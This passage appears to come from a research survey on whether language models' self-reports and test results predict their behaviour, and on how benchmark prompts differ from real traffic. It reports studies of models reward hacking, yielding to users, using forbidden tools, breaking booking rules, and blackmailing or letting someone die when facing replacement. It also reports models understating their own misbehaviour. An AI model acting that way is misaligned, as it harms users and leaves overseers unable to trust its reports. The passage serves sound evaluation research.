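| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Model that tends to disagree | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Each of the two people gets the same score on either item. The model that agrees with both items scores as neurotic on the first and calm on the second, so its measured personality depends on the choice of items.

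The general version is a simple equation for the answer $x_{ij}$ that respondent $i$ gives to item $j$:

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is their response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The keying $k_j$ is $+1$ for an ordinary item and $-1$ for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging a respondent's raw answers over the ordinary items gives about $\theta_i+b_i$, and averaging over the reverse-keyed items gives about $2m-\theta_i+b_i$. Calling these averages $F_i$ and $R_i$, one can solve for both unknowns:

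$$\hat\theta_i=m+\tfrac12(F_i-R_i)\qquad\qquad \hat b_i=\tfrac12(F_i+R_i)-m$$

The agreeing model has $F=R=4$, so its estimated trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is +1. The anxious person has a trait score of 4 and no bias.

The correlation $\rho$ between the averages $F$ and $R$ shows whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the ordinary items agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, so $\rho$ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, those who agree more with the ordinary items also agree more with the reverse-keyed ones, so $\rho$ is positive. When there is little noise, the share of the variation that comes from bias is $(1+\rho)/2$.

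Meyer and colleagues compared their models with 20,993 people who had answered the same 300 items. They then added 24 measures of risk-taking, some using questionnaires and others using choices between gambles.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items, across the Big Five | −0.69 to −0.82 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
| Share of differences due to response bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |
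| Correlation between a test's share of reverse-keyed items and its apparent reliability | −0.41 | −0.95 |

The last row shows how earlier studies could find good reliability. Suppose half the models in a group answer 4 to everything and the other half answer 2. On a test with no reverse-keyed items, every item correlates perfectly with every other, and alpha is 1. On a balanced test, where half the items are reverse-keyed, about half of the correlations become −1 after scoring, and the average falls to roughly zero. The real models came close to this. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, and below zero on balanced tests.

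Better models have less of this bias. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Size made little difference among the open models. Some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so sycophancy alone doesn't explain the bias.

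The figure of 81–90% describes differences between models. Models with nearly identical dispositions would also show little variation in traits, and 46 of the 56 were open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. But anyone who uses a questionnaire to decide which of two models is more reckless relies on these differences. A balanced questionnaire is a partial remedy, because the bias cancels out of the average, as in the last column of the example. Finding out whether the corrected score predicts behaviour then requires experiments.

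### Comparing the scores with behaviour

Han and colleagues gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation, then had them do tasks that psychologists use on people. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

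About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. That is more than chance alone would usually produce, so the answers and the behaviour may be at least weakly related. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in studies of people, and chance would give 50%. A link whose direction can't be predicted is no use for forecasting, because one has to measure the behaviour first to learn the direction. The largest models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, which matched the human direction 82% of the time, was clearly above chance.

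A card game is very different from a statement about one's own character, so a poor match between the two might only mean that the task was unsuitable. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) addressed this by building their test from the questionnaire items. They turned 155 statements into 2,262 requests for advice, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The models answered in their own words, and another model matched each answer to one of the two actions.

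The models' self-ratings of impulsiveness often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others. For this comparison, the team used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so a model did not count as inconsistent for making a sensible exception. All 25 models also rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This second result is weaker evidence, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the writers made the impulsive option.

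Song and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires produce tidy profiles because models can tell what each item measures. For example, "has a forgiving nature" obviously describes an agreeable person, so a model trained to be pleasant can give the pleasant answer every time. When the team asked models which trait or value an item measured, the models' average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the questionnaires, but 0.09 for realistic conversations that expressed the same traits less openly.

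The team then reworded the items to make their purpose less obvious. Instead of "is talkative", for instance, an item described someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. After the rewording, the intended trait explained 24% of the variation in Big Five answers, down from 49%. For the value items, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance.

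To measure behaviour, Song and colleagues used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five prewritten responses. Ratings by 681 people had linked many of the responses to particular values or traits. The team calculated the log-probability of each response under each of eight open models. To score a value, they averaged the log-probabilities of the responses expressing it within each request, then averaged across requests, so that every request with such a response counted equally. They then ranked the values within each model. Two versions of the value questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but these rankings correlated with those from the response probabilities at only about 0.3. For the Big Five, two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.77 and with the response probabilities at 0.26 and 0.11.

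Part of this gap may come from how the model's behavior was measured. The log-probability of a whole paragraph depends on its phrasing and length as well as the values in it, and in these data, responses that express the same value did not get similar scores at all. The scores may therefore be too noisy for any questionnaire to predict well. However, correcting for length did not remove the gap, and people's questionnaire answers did predict which of the same responses they identified with.

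The studies also tested personas, which companies often assign to models through a system prompt. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but the models' tendency to give in to the user changed little and inconsistently. Song and colleagues assigned ages, sexes, political leanings and levels of education. The models' questionnaire answers shifted in much the same way as answers differ between real groups of Europeans, but the shifts in response probabilities were unrelated to those differences. Contreras credits Serapio-García and colleagues with showing that a prompted personality appears in the text a model writes, so a model can evidently write like a character without making the decisions that character would make.

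### A questionnaire written for language models

The problem may be that the Big Five describe people. Human questionnaires include items of little use for a chatbot, such as whether it likes parties, and none on needless disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about language model behavior and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Five traits emerged from the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers are across a scale's items, was at least 0.93 for all five. About half of the directly worded items were reverse-keyed, so that agreement meant a lower score on the trait, but the final scales for boldness and verbosity kept few of these.

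To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user prompts. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the five traits, and three language models rated all of them.

| Correlation across the 25 models | Self-report and people | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
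| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges saw real differences between the models that the models' own answers hardly reflected. On every trait but verbosity, the questionnaire scored far below the noise ceiling for the first column, which is between 0.55 and 0.78. It failed most clearly on guardedness, because people rated that trait most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

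Verbosity is a partial exception, but its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-rated verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. With 25 models and 20 prompts, a moderate link for any single trait could still exist, but the interval for the average of the five traits has an upper limit of 0.18.

Two further results give reason to doubt such scores. Contreras also wrote short multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies as the direct statements, but the models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, so a developer who checked the questionnaire against model judges alone would have concluded that it worked.

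### When specific questions do predict behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *The Personality Illusion*, argues that such tests were unfair to self-report. In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20. Psychologists get much better predictions, with correlations around 0.47, by asking people what they intend to do in a particular situation. This approach follows the theory of planned behaviour, which treats intention as the most direct cause of action. For a card game, such a question might ask whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully, whereas a Big Five item would ask whether they are a cautious person. Earlier studies had also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, which gave a stated intention little chance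 to influence behaviour in the task.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested both points on 11 models and four tasks like those in the earlier study. For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and slant of the questions to get 54 conditions, then checked whether behaviour changed along with the answers.

| Correlation of specific questions with behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
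|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence judgements) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and tasks are in the same conversation, the first three tasks average 0.40, close to the human figure. No Big Five trait exceeded 0.07 on any of these tasks. So specific questions predict behaviour much better than broad ones, at least while the answers are still in the model's context.

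People who ask a model for help don't begin by giving it a questionnaire, so the column for separate conversations is the relevant one. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation there. Qwen 235B had also done best in the study by Han and colleagues, but its correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Models answered the questions about giving in to users fairly similarly in both set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one set-up was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Answering the questions had changed what the models did next. A developer could perhaps use this effect to steer a model, but it also means that the answers are a poor guide to how a model behaves when it hasn't been asked the questions first.

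Honesty held up better, presumably because a model's confidence judgements depend less on the preceding conversation. Stereotyping was stable, but the more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. A developer who took the stated intention at face value would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion. The team had expected this reversal because studies of people sometimes find it too.

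These correlations were also measured within single models. They show whether a model's behaviour changes with its answers as conditions change, but not whether the answers can rank two models or predict how often a model will behave a certain way. An even more specific question would ask the model for that rate, as Blandfort and Pawar did.

### Forced choices in concrete situations

If descriptions of behaviour predict so little, researchers can sample the behaviour instead. Liu and colleagues wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as financial risk-taking, modesty and yielding to pressure. Each scenario offers two courses of action, and both must be sensible so that a model cannot just choose the nicer one. In some scenarios the model decides for itself, in others it advises a user on everyday life or on a task, and in the rest it carries out the task. A model's profile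 is the share of scenarios in which it chose each kind of action.

These profiles differed from questionnaire scores on the same 20 patterns by an average of 22.7 percentage points. When the team split the scenarios in half, the profiles from the two halves correlated at 0.93, but this again measures only reliability. Forced choices are also open to response bias. Meyer and colleagues found that models choosing between gambles often favoured a label or position regardless of what it stood for, so a forced-choice test has to swap the options around.

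Liu and colleagues compared each model's profiles across the kinds of interaction, which is the closest they came to testing prediction. The profiles correlated at 0.76 on average. The correlation was highest between the two kinds of advice, at 0.89, and only 0.63 between the model's own choices and its work on tasks. They also found that the kinds of interaction partly share a mechanism. They identified patterns of internal activity that distinguish the two options when a model decides for itself. Adding these patterns to a model's activity also shifted its choices on tasks, by 67 percentage points between the two extremes.

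These results only show how well responses to one set of written scenarios predict responses to another. Neither Liu and colleagues nor any of the questionnaire studies compared the profiles with production traffic. Forced choices at least measure decisions rather than self-descriptions, but the figure of 0.63 is a reason to test a model on the kind of work it will do, even when its profile from other situations is highly repeatable.

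## Do a model's results on some tests predict its behaviour on others?

No developer can test everything users will ask, so a behavioural profile is useful only if results on some questions carry over to others. Some researchers have studied this by predicting whether a model will answer a given new question correctly, and others by predicting how often it will misbehave in a particular kind of situation.

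### Rating questions and models on the same scales

A model's average benchmark score is a poor guide to how it will do on a new question, because the score depends on how hard the benchmark was. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure a model's abilities separately from the difficulty of the questions. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one demand of a question from level 0 to level 5 and above. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone has moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth measure is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with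 four options.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team takes the questions at each level for which no other demand is higher, so that failures mostly reflect the demand in question. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate:

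$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(A-d)}}$$

Here $d$ is the demand level, $k$ is how steeply success falls, and $A$ is the ability, the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, $A$ is 4.3. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's average score on this set would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

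The 18 abilities make up the model's profile, which researchers can compare with the demands of a benchmark. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues describe a small DeepSeek reasoning model that scored 90.5% on one set of maths problems and 13.3% on another. Its abilities on three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. The demands of a typical problem on those scales were 0 to 2 in the easy set and around 4 or 5 in the hard set.

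Ability scores above 5 are less reliable, because the ratings stop at 5 and half the weight in fitting each curve goes to an assumed success rate of zero at level 20.

The main predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The team trains one for each model, using the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model got that question right. The forest then gives a probability of success for any new question that has ratings. It does not use the profile of fitted abilities, which is easier to read but predicts less well.

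### How accuracy falls on unfamiliar questions

The team compared this predictor with two others that use the text of the question instead of the ratings. One is a language model they trained to predict success, and the other is a random forest that uses an average of numerical representations of the words. They tested all three on new questions from familiar benchmarks, then on tasks and whole benchmarks they had left out of the training data. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, averaged over 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

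| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar benchmarks, the ratings predict success no better than a language model that reads the question. They outperform text-based predictors on new benchmarks, where the patterns those predictors learned no longer hold. The ratings also give well-calibrated probabilities, with an average gap between predicted and actual success of about 1 percentage point on familiar benchmarks and 4 on new ones.

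The loss on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. The figure for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the figure for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so they would need even harder questions.

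Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. The matching figure in the paper is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar benchmarks. AUROC differs from accuracy because it measures how well predictions rank successes above failures. Predicting that o1 would succeed on every question would be right 84% of the time but give an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

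Even 0.84 is probably inflated. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on the hardest of the 20 benchmarks to 99% on the easiest, so a predictor could do well just by recognising which benchmark a question came from. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by training and testing predictors on a single benchmark of exam questions, MMLU-Pro. They paired 41 models with 12 simple predictors based on the question's text. Most of the 492 pairs had an AUROC close to 0.5, and the best were near 0.7. Zhou and colleagues got 0.81 from a similar predictor, so much of that score may come from the mixture of benchmarks.

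*PredictaBoard* also measures how useful a prediction is to someone using the model. Suppose a company wants at most 10% of the answers it accepts to be wrong, and the model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. With a perfect predictor, the company could accept about 777 questions, made up of the 700 successes and 77 failures. With a useless predictor, it would have no way to pick out an acceptable group. Pacchiardi and colleagues compute the share of questions that could be accepted for each pair of model and predictor. The best pairs did fairly well when 20% of answers could be wrong, but the share fell sharply at 10% and was almost zero for tolerances below 5%. The share was also lower when they applied the predictors to another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs did best there.

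### From abilities to tendencies

More ability never hurts on these scales, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model has to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the long shot, which is worth $5 on average. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and model the chance of success as

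$$P(\text{success})\propto\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before, $a$ is its steepness and $\theta$ is the strength of the model's tendency. They scale the result to be 1 in the middle of the band and about 0.5 at its edges. A language model sets the limits from a rubric, and the estimate of $\theta$ is the value that makes the model's actual successes and failures most likely.

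When the team used system prompts to make models more or less risk-averse, the estimated $\theta$ usually followed the instructions closely, with correlations above 0.9 for most models. But ratings of tendencies added little to predictions about ordinary questions. On six existing benchmarks, adding these ratings to the 18 demand ratings raised AUROC by 0.0015 when the benchmarks were familiar, which could easily be chance, and by 0.019 when they were new.

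The outcome in that test was whether the model answered correctly, and a tendency such as risk-seeking may have little effect on answers to a law school entrance exam. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but they have not tested this. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the rubrics from four tendencies to 28, which should make it easier to test.

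### Predicting rates of misbehaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves: What Language Models Say About Themselves Is Generic*, Blandfort and Pawar predicted behaviour itself. They used nine evaluations, each measuring a rate in several situations.

| Evaluation | Rate measured | What counts as one situation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Correct answers to exam questions | A school or university subject |
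| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | A subject |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | A subject |
| DiscrimEval | Difference in favourable decisions, such as loans, between groups | A type of decision and a group |
| MASK | Asserting something the model believes to be false | A topic and a style of pressure |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | A task |
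| τ²-bench, policy | Changing an airline booking against the rules | A customer request |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Handing the customer to a human | A customer request |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | A scenario, a goal and a threat |

Six of the twelve model entries are small or medium-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Fifteen methods predict the rate in each situation. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations, calculated separately for each model and evaluation and then averaged.

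With so many methods and prompts, some would do well by luck. Blandfort and Pawar guarded against this by dividing the situations into a development set and a test set. Of the exam subjects, for example, 34 went into the development set and 23 into the test set. Agentic misalignment had no development set. Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording of each method on the development set using only the six smaller models, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the test set once. Nine of their 13 expectations held, one held in part and three failed.

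The study excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. In six, the measured rates were too noisy. In the other nine, the model never misbehaved in any test situation, so there was no order to predict. Most of these nine involved Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5, so the study provides the least evidence about the models that behaved best. A model may also misbehave at a low rate without doing so in any test. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning broke no airline rules in seven tasks with eight attempts each, but a model that broke them in 1% of attempts would have a 57% chance of the same result.

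The results for all fifteen methods were as follows.

| Information used | Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| | The model, choosing between two values | 0.09 |
| | The model, comparing two situations | 0.22 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
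| | An outside analyst | 0.28 |
| | An outside analyst, given the rates as one block of text | 0.30 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| | The model, comparing two sets of questions | 0.22 |
| Invented scenarios | The model's responses to them | 0.14 |
| | The same, with scenarios based on the exact questions | 0.11 |
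| Other models only | Their average self-report | 0.10 |
| | Their average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

### What a model knows about itself

When a model was given only a description, its predictions about its own behaviour were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. More information helped, but even when shown the exact questions, a typical model reached only about 27% of the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allowed. On evaluations where a model works as an agent, it saw only the start of each task, so some of its errors there may come from the difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction.

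The gain from more information did not depend on the question being about the model itself. The same question about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28, against 0.24 for the question about the model, a difference well within what chance could produce. The 0.35 from other models' answers comes from averaging over many models, which removes noise, so it is fairer to compare one model's answers at a time. A single model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

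The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which was given the model's name and its measured rates in other situations. It made better use of this record than the model itself did. Claude Sonnet 4 might just be a better forecaster, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models make predictions from the records of all six. On average, the models predicted about equally well from their own record (0.24) and from another model's (0.25). A record of past behaviour is useful evidence, but a model has no advantage over other models in predicting from its own.

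Larger models did not clearly predict their own behaviour better. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the self-reports of the three leading models were better than those of the smaller ones by only 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is possible. Where the leading models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better, which suggests they know more about how AI assistants usually behave.

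Training can teach a model to predict its own behaviour, but it also changes that behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models became better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the skill did not carry over broadly to other evaluations. The models also started to behave differently, so their predictions could partly describe how they behaved before the training. A developer who trained a candidate model to predict itself would therefore have to measure its behaviour again afterwards.

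### Shared and model-specific behaviour

The average behaviour of the other models was the best predictor, with an overall correlation of 0.53, but the correlation varied widely between evaluations. It was 0.89 for reward hacking and 0.83 for exam accuracy, because most models hack rewards or answer incorrectly in the same subjects. It was 0.46 for PropensityBench, 0.31 for discrimination and −0.09 for breaking airline rules.

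Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the model-specific share of the variation is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, 0.10 for reward hacking and 0.97 for the airline rules. The airline rules therefore left a lot of model-specific variation to predict, but models that saw the opening of each task reached a correlation of only 0.11.

The 0.97 is rough, since it rests on seven test tasks per model and depends on which other models are in the group. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares only to rank the evaluations. A model may also be unable to report some of what is specific to it. Still, the pattern is inconvenient for developers, because other models' results predict performance best on exam questions, which are cheap to test directly, and much less well on several of the agent tasks, which are expensive to test.

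The average of other models, like the previous-rate baseline, uses no information about the candidate, so it would miss an unusual fault. Its predictions were off by 18 percentage points on average, so even on these tests it doesn't replace measuring the candidate.

### The self-flattering bias

Models make more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is clearly bad, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. Models also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves, so they were not just choosing low numbers.

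Part of the explanation is that a model tends to state what it should do when asked "would you", but to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents. In a separate check on the smaller models, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question was changed to AI agents in general. Models also denied misbehaviour more strongly when the question described it more explicitly. A small Gemini model put its rate of reward hacking at 75% on average when given the ordinary description, but its estimate dropped to zero when the researchers spelled out that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

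Asking about AI agents in general removes much of this bias but can introduce a different error. For reward hacking, the general question gave rates 31 points too high on average, while the question about the model itself gave rates only 2 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar also added this comparison after seeing the test results. A developer could reasonably treat a model's answer of "I would never do that" as no evidence of safety, but could not get a forecast by applying a standard correction to it.

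### Why invented scenarios mostly failed

Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write 25 scenarios for each situation from a short description. The model under test responded twice to each scenario, and a grader counted how often it misbehaved. This method reached only 0.14, although it was the most expensive and one would expect watching a model to work better than asking it.

The invented scenarios were too mild, giving rates 11 points too low on average. For the exam-based evaluations, the description gives little more than the subject, so invented questions about astronomy, for example, may also differ from the real ones in how difficult or tempting they are. That may be why the correlation was 0.01 for exam accuracy and −0.15 for reward hacking.

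On agentic misalignment, the same method reached a correlation of 0.56, better than any other. In these scenarios an AI agent typically learns that someone plans to replace it or that its goal conflicts with the company's, and the goal and threat vary between situations. Blandfort and Pawar think the short descriptions led the scenario writer to reduce each case to the decision that mattered. When they gave it the full original prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. The scenario writer imitated the format, an inbox full of emails, but usually left out the pressure that made models misbehave. In the scenario where someone may die, models misbehaved at rates of up to 85% in the original but behaved well in nearly all the new versions.

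This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known. Seeing the exact questions had helped the scenario writer on the development sets, and the expectation that it would help again was one of the three that failed. The 0.56 also comes from only seven model entries, because the other five never misbehaved. Simulated audits rely on invented scenarios too, though these are usually written much more carefully. The result is a warning that a scenario can closely resemble the real situation and still not produce the same behaviour.

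### Cases where stated preferences do predict behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings. The studies include *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* by Slama and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, and *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* by Chiu and colleagues (2025), which tests how models rank competing values. Blandfort and Pawar do not dispute that these predictions worked, but they object that the studies did not compare them with a forecast made without information about the particular model. If most assistants state a similar preference and act on it, stated preferences will match behaviour even when they contain no information about how one model differs from another.

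That objection matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know how a candidate model differs from earlier ones, but less to one who only wants a forecast, since a correct prediction is useful whatever its source.

Their own data contain some exceptions. After they removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, a model's answers about the exact questions still correlated with its behaviour at 0.12. Most of this came from discrimination (0.15) and sycophancy (0.21). They had predicted the discrimination result in advance, which makes it more credible. The remaining correlation could still come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

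Some models also rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they most often gave in to the user. Someone who had already measured part of the same model's behaviour could reverse these ratings and use them. On the development set, this raised one method's correlation on sycophancy from 0.23 to 0.35. For most other methods and evaluations, it made the predictions slightly worse.

### From another test to real use

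All of these studies predicted results on other tests, and none checked its predictions against production traffic. Blandfort and Pawar weight every situation equally, so a rare subject counts as much as one that users ask about every day. Their evaluations also put models under deliberate pressure, which makes misbehaviour common enough to measure. An average error of 18 percentage points is more than fifty times the rate of the most common misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4's traffic. The errors would presumably be smaller in production, where misbehaviour is rarer, but we can't tell from these experiments how much smaller.

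It is also uncertain whether deployed behaviour would be easier or harder to predict than these test results. The evaluations are public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them, which should make the models' own results easier to predict. Real conversations are more varied, and an ordering of 23 exam subjects may have little to do with which users get a bad answer. But a developer has the previous-rate baseline, which these experiments lacked. Other models' behaviour was a strong predictor here, which suggests that a closely related model's record should be a good guide.

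## How do test prompts differ from real use, and why does it matter?

A test can measure the right behaviour and still give the wrong rate, because testers and users send the model different prompts. A behaviour's rate in use is an average over situations, $r=\sum_x Q(x)\,f(x)$, where $Q(x)$ is a situation's share of real use and $f(x)$ is the probability of the behaviour in that situation. A test has its own mix of situations, $P(x)$. Its score will match the rate in use if $P$ and $Q$ are the same and the model behaves in the test as it does in the product.

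Distribution shift between the two mixes can come from the testers' choice of prompts, or from real traffic varying with the time, the place and the people using the model. The system around the model, including settings such as how long it reasons, can also change $f(x)$. Users react to the model by rephrasing requests it refused or bringing it harder work after it did well, so $Q$ partly depends on which model the developer releases.

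When the mix of prompts changes but $f$ stays the same, statisticians call the change covariate shift. This is the easiest case to correct, because everything the testers learned about $f$ is still true.

### How the better-scoring model can be worse in use

Suppose hard prompts make up 90% of a benchmark but only 0.1% of real traffic, and a developer is choosing between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
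|---|---|---|
| Failures on hard prompts | 10% | 5% |
| Failures on ordinary prompts | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Failures on the benchmark | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Failures in real use | 0.020% | 0.055% |

Model A fails twice as often as model B on the benchmark, but in use B fails about 2.7 times as often as A. Nearly all the benchmark failures come from hard prompts, where B is better. In use, 999 prompts in 1,000 are ordinary, and B's higher failure rate on those outweighs its advantage on hard prompts. B would be safer only if hard prompts made up more than about 0.8% of traffic.

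Real models show similar reversals. Williams and colleagues compare four models' failure rates on OpenAI's hard prompts with their rates in production. The rates for two categories follow.

| | Violent wrongdoing: hard prompts | Violent wrongdoing: production, per 100,000 | Sexual content: hard prompts | Sexual content: production, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
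| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 | 6.7% | 110.2 |

GPT-5 did best on the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing and worst in production. Changes in what users asked between releases may explain some of this but can't explain all of it, because the rate also fell when the team replayed ordinary conversations with both models, from 26.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 14.3 for GPT-5.1.

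Across nine categories and three changes of model, the test rate and the production rate moved in opposite directions in 8 of 27 cases. Most of these changes were small, and the production rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in only three of the eight cases. Some of the differences on the test may also be due to chance. For hate, the two rates moved in the same direction in all three changes of model.

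Williams and colleagues tried to use earlier models to convert test scores into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the test and production rates, but they had data from only three earlier models. For sexual content, the line slopes downwards, so a worse test score predicts a lower rate in production. It gives a little over 50 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, less than half the actual rate.

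### How far benchmark prompts are from real ones

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, both in the words they shared and in numerical representations of their meaning.

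The benchmarks' designers set out to collect harmful requests, so their prompts predictably differ from real queries. More surprisingly, on other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. A good result on both is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use.

Suppose a model answers all 520 AdvBench prompts safely. If the prompts were independent draws, one could be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.57% of prompts of that kind. As Kaur points out, this puts no limit on the failure rate in use. The model could fail every time on some kind of prompt that is common in traffic but missing from the benchmark. Estimating the failure rate in use from the benchmark result requires an assumption about how the two sets of prompts are related.

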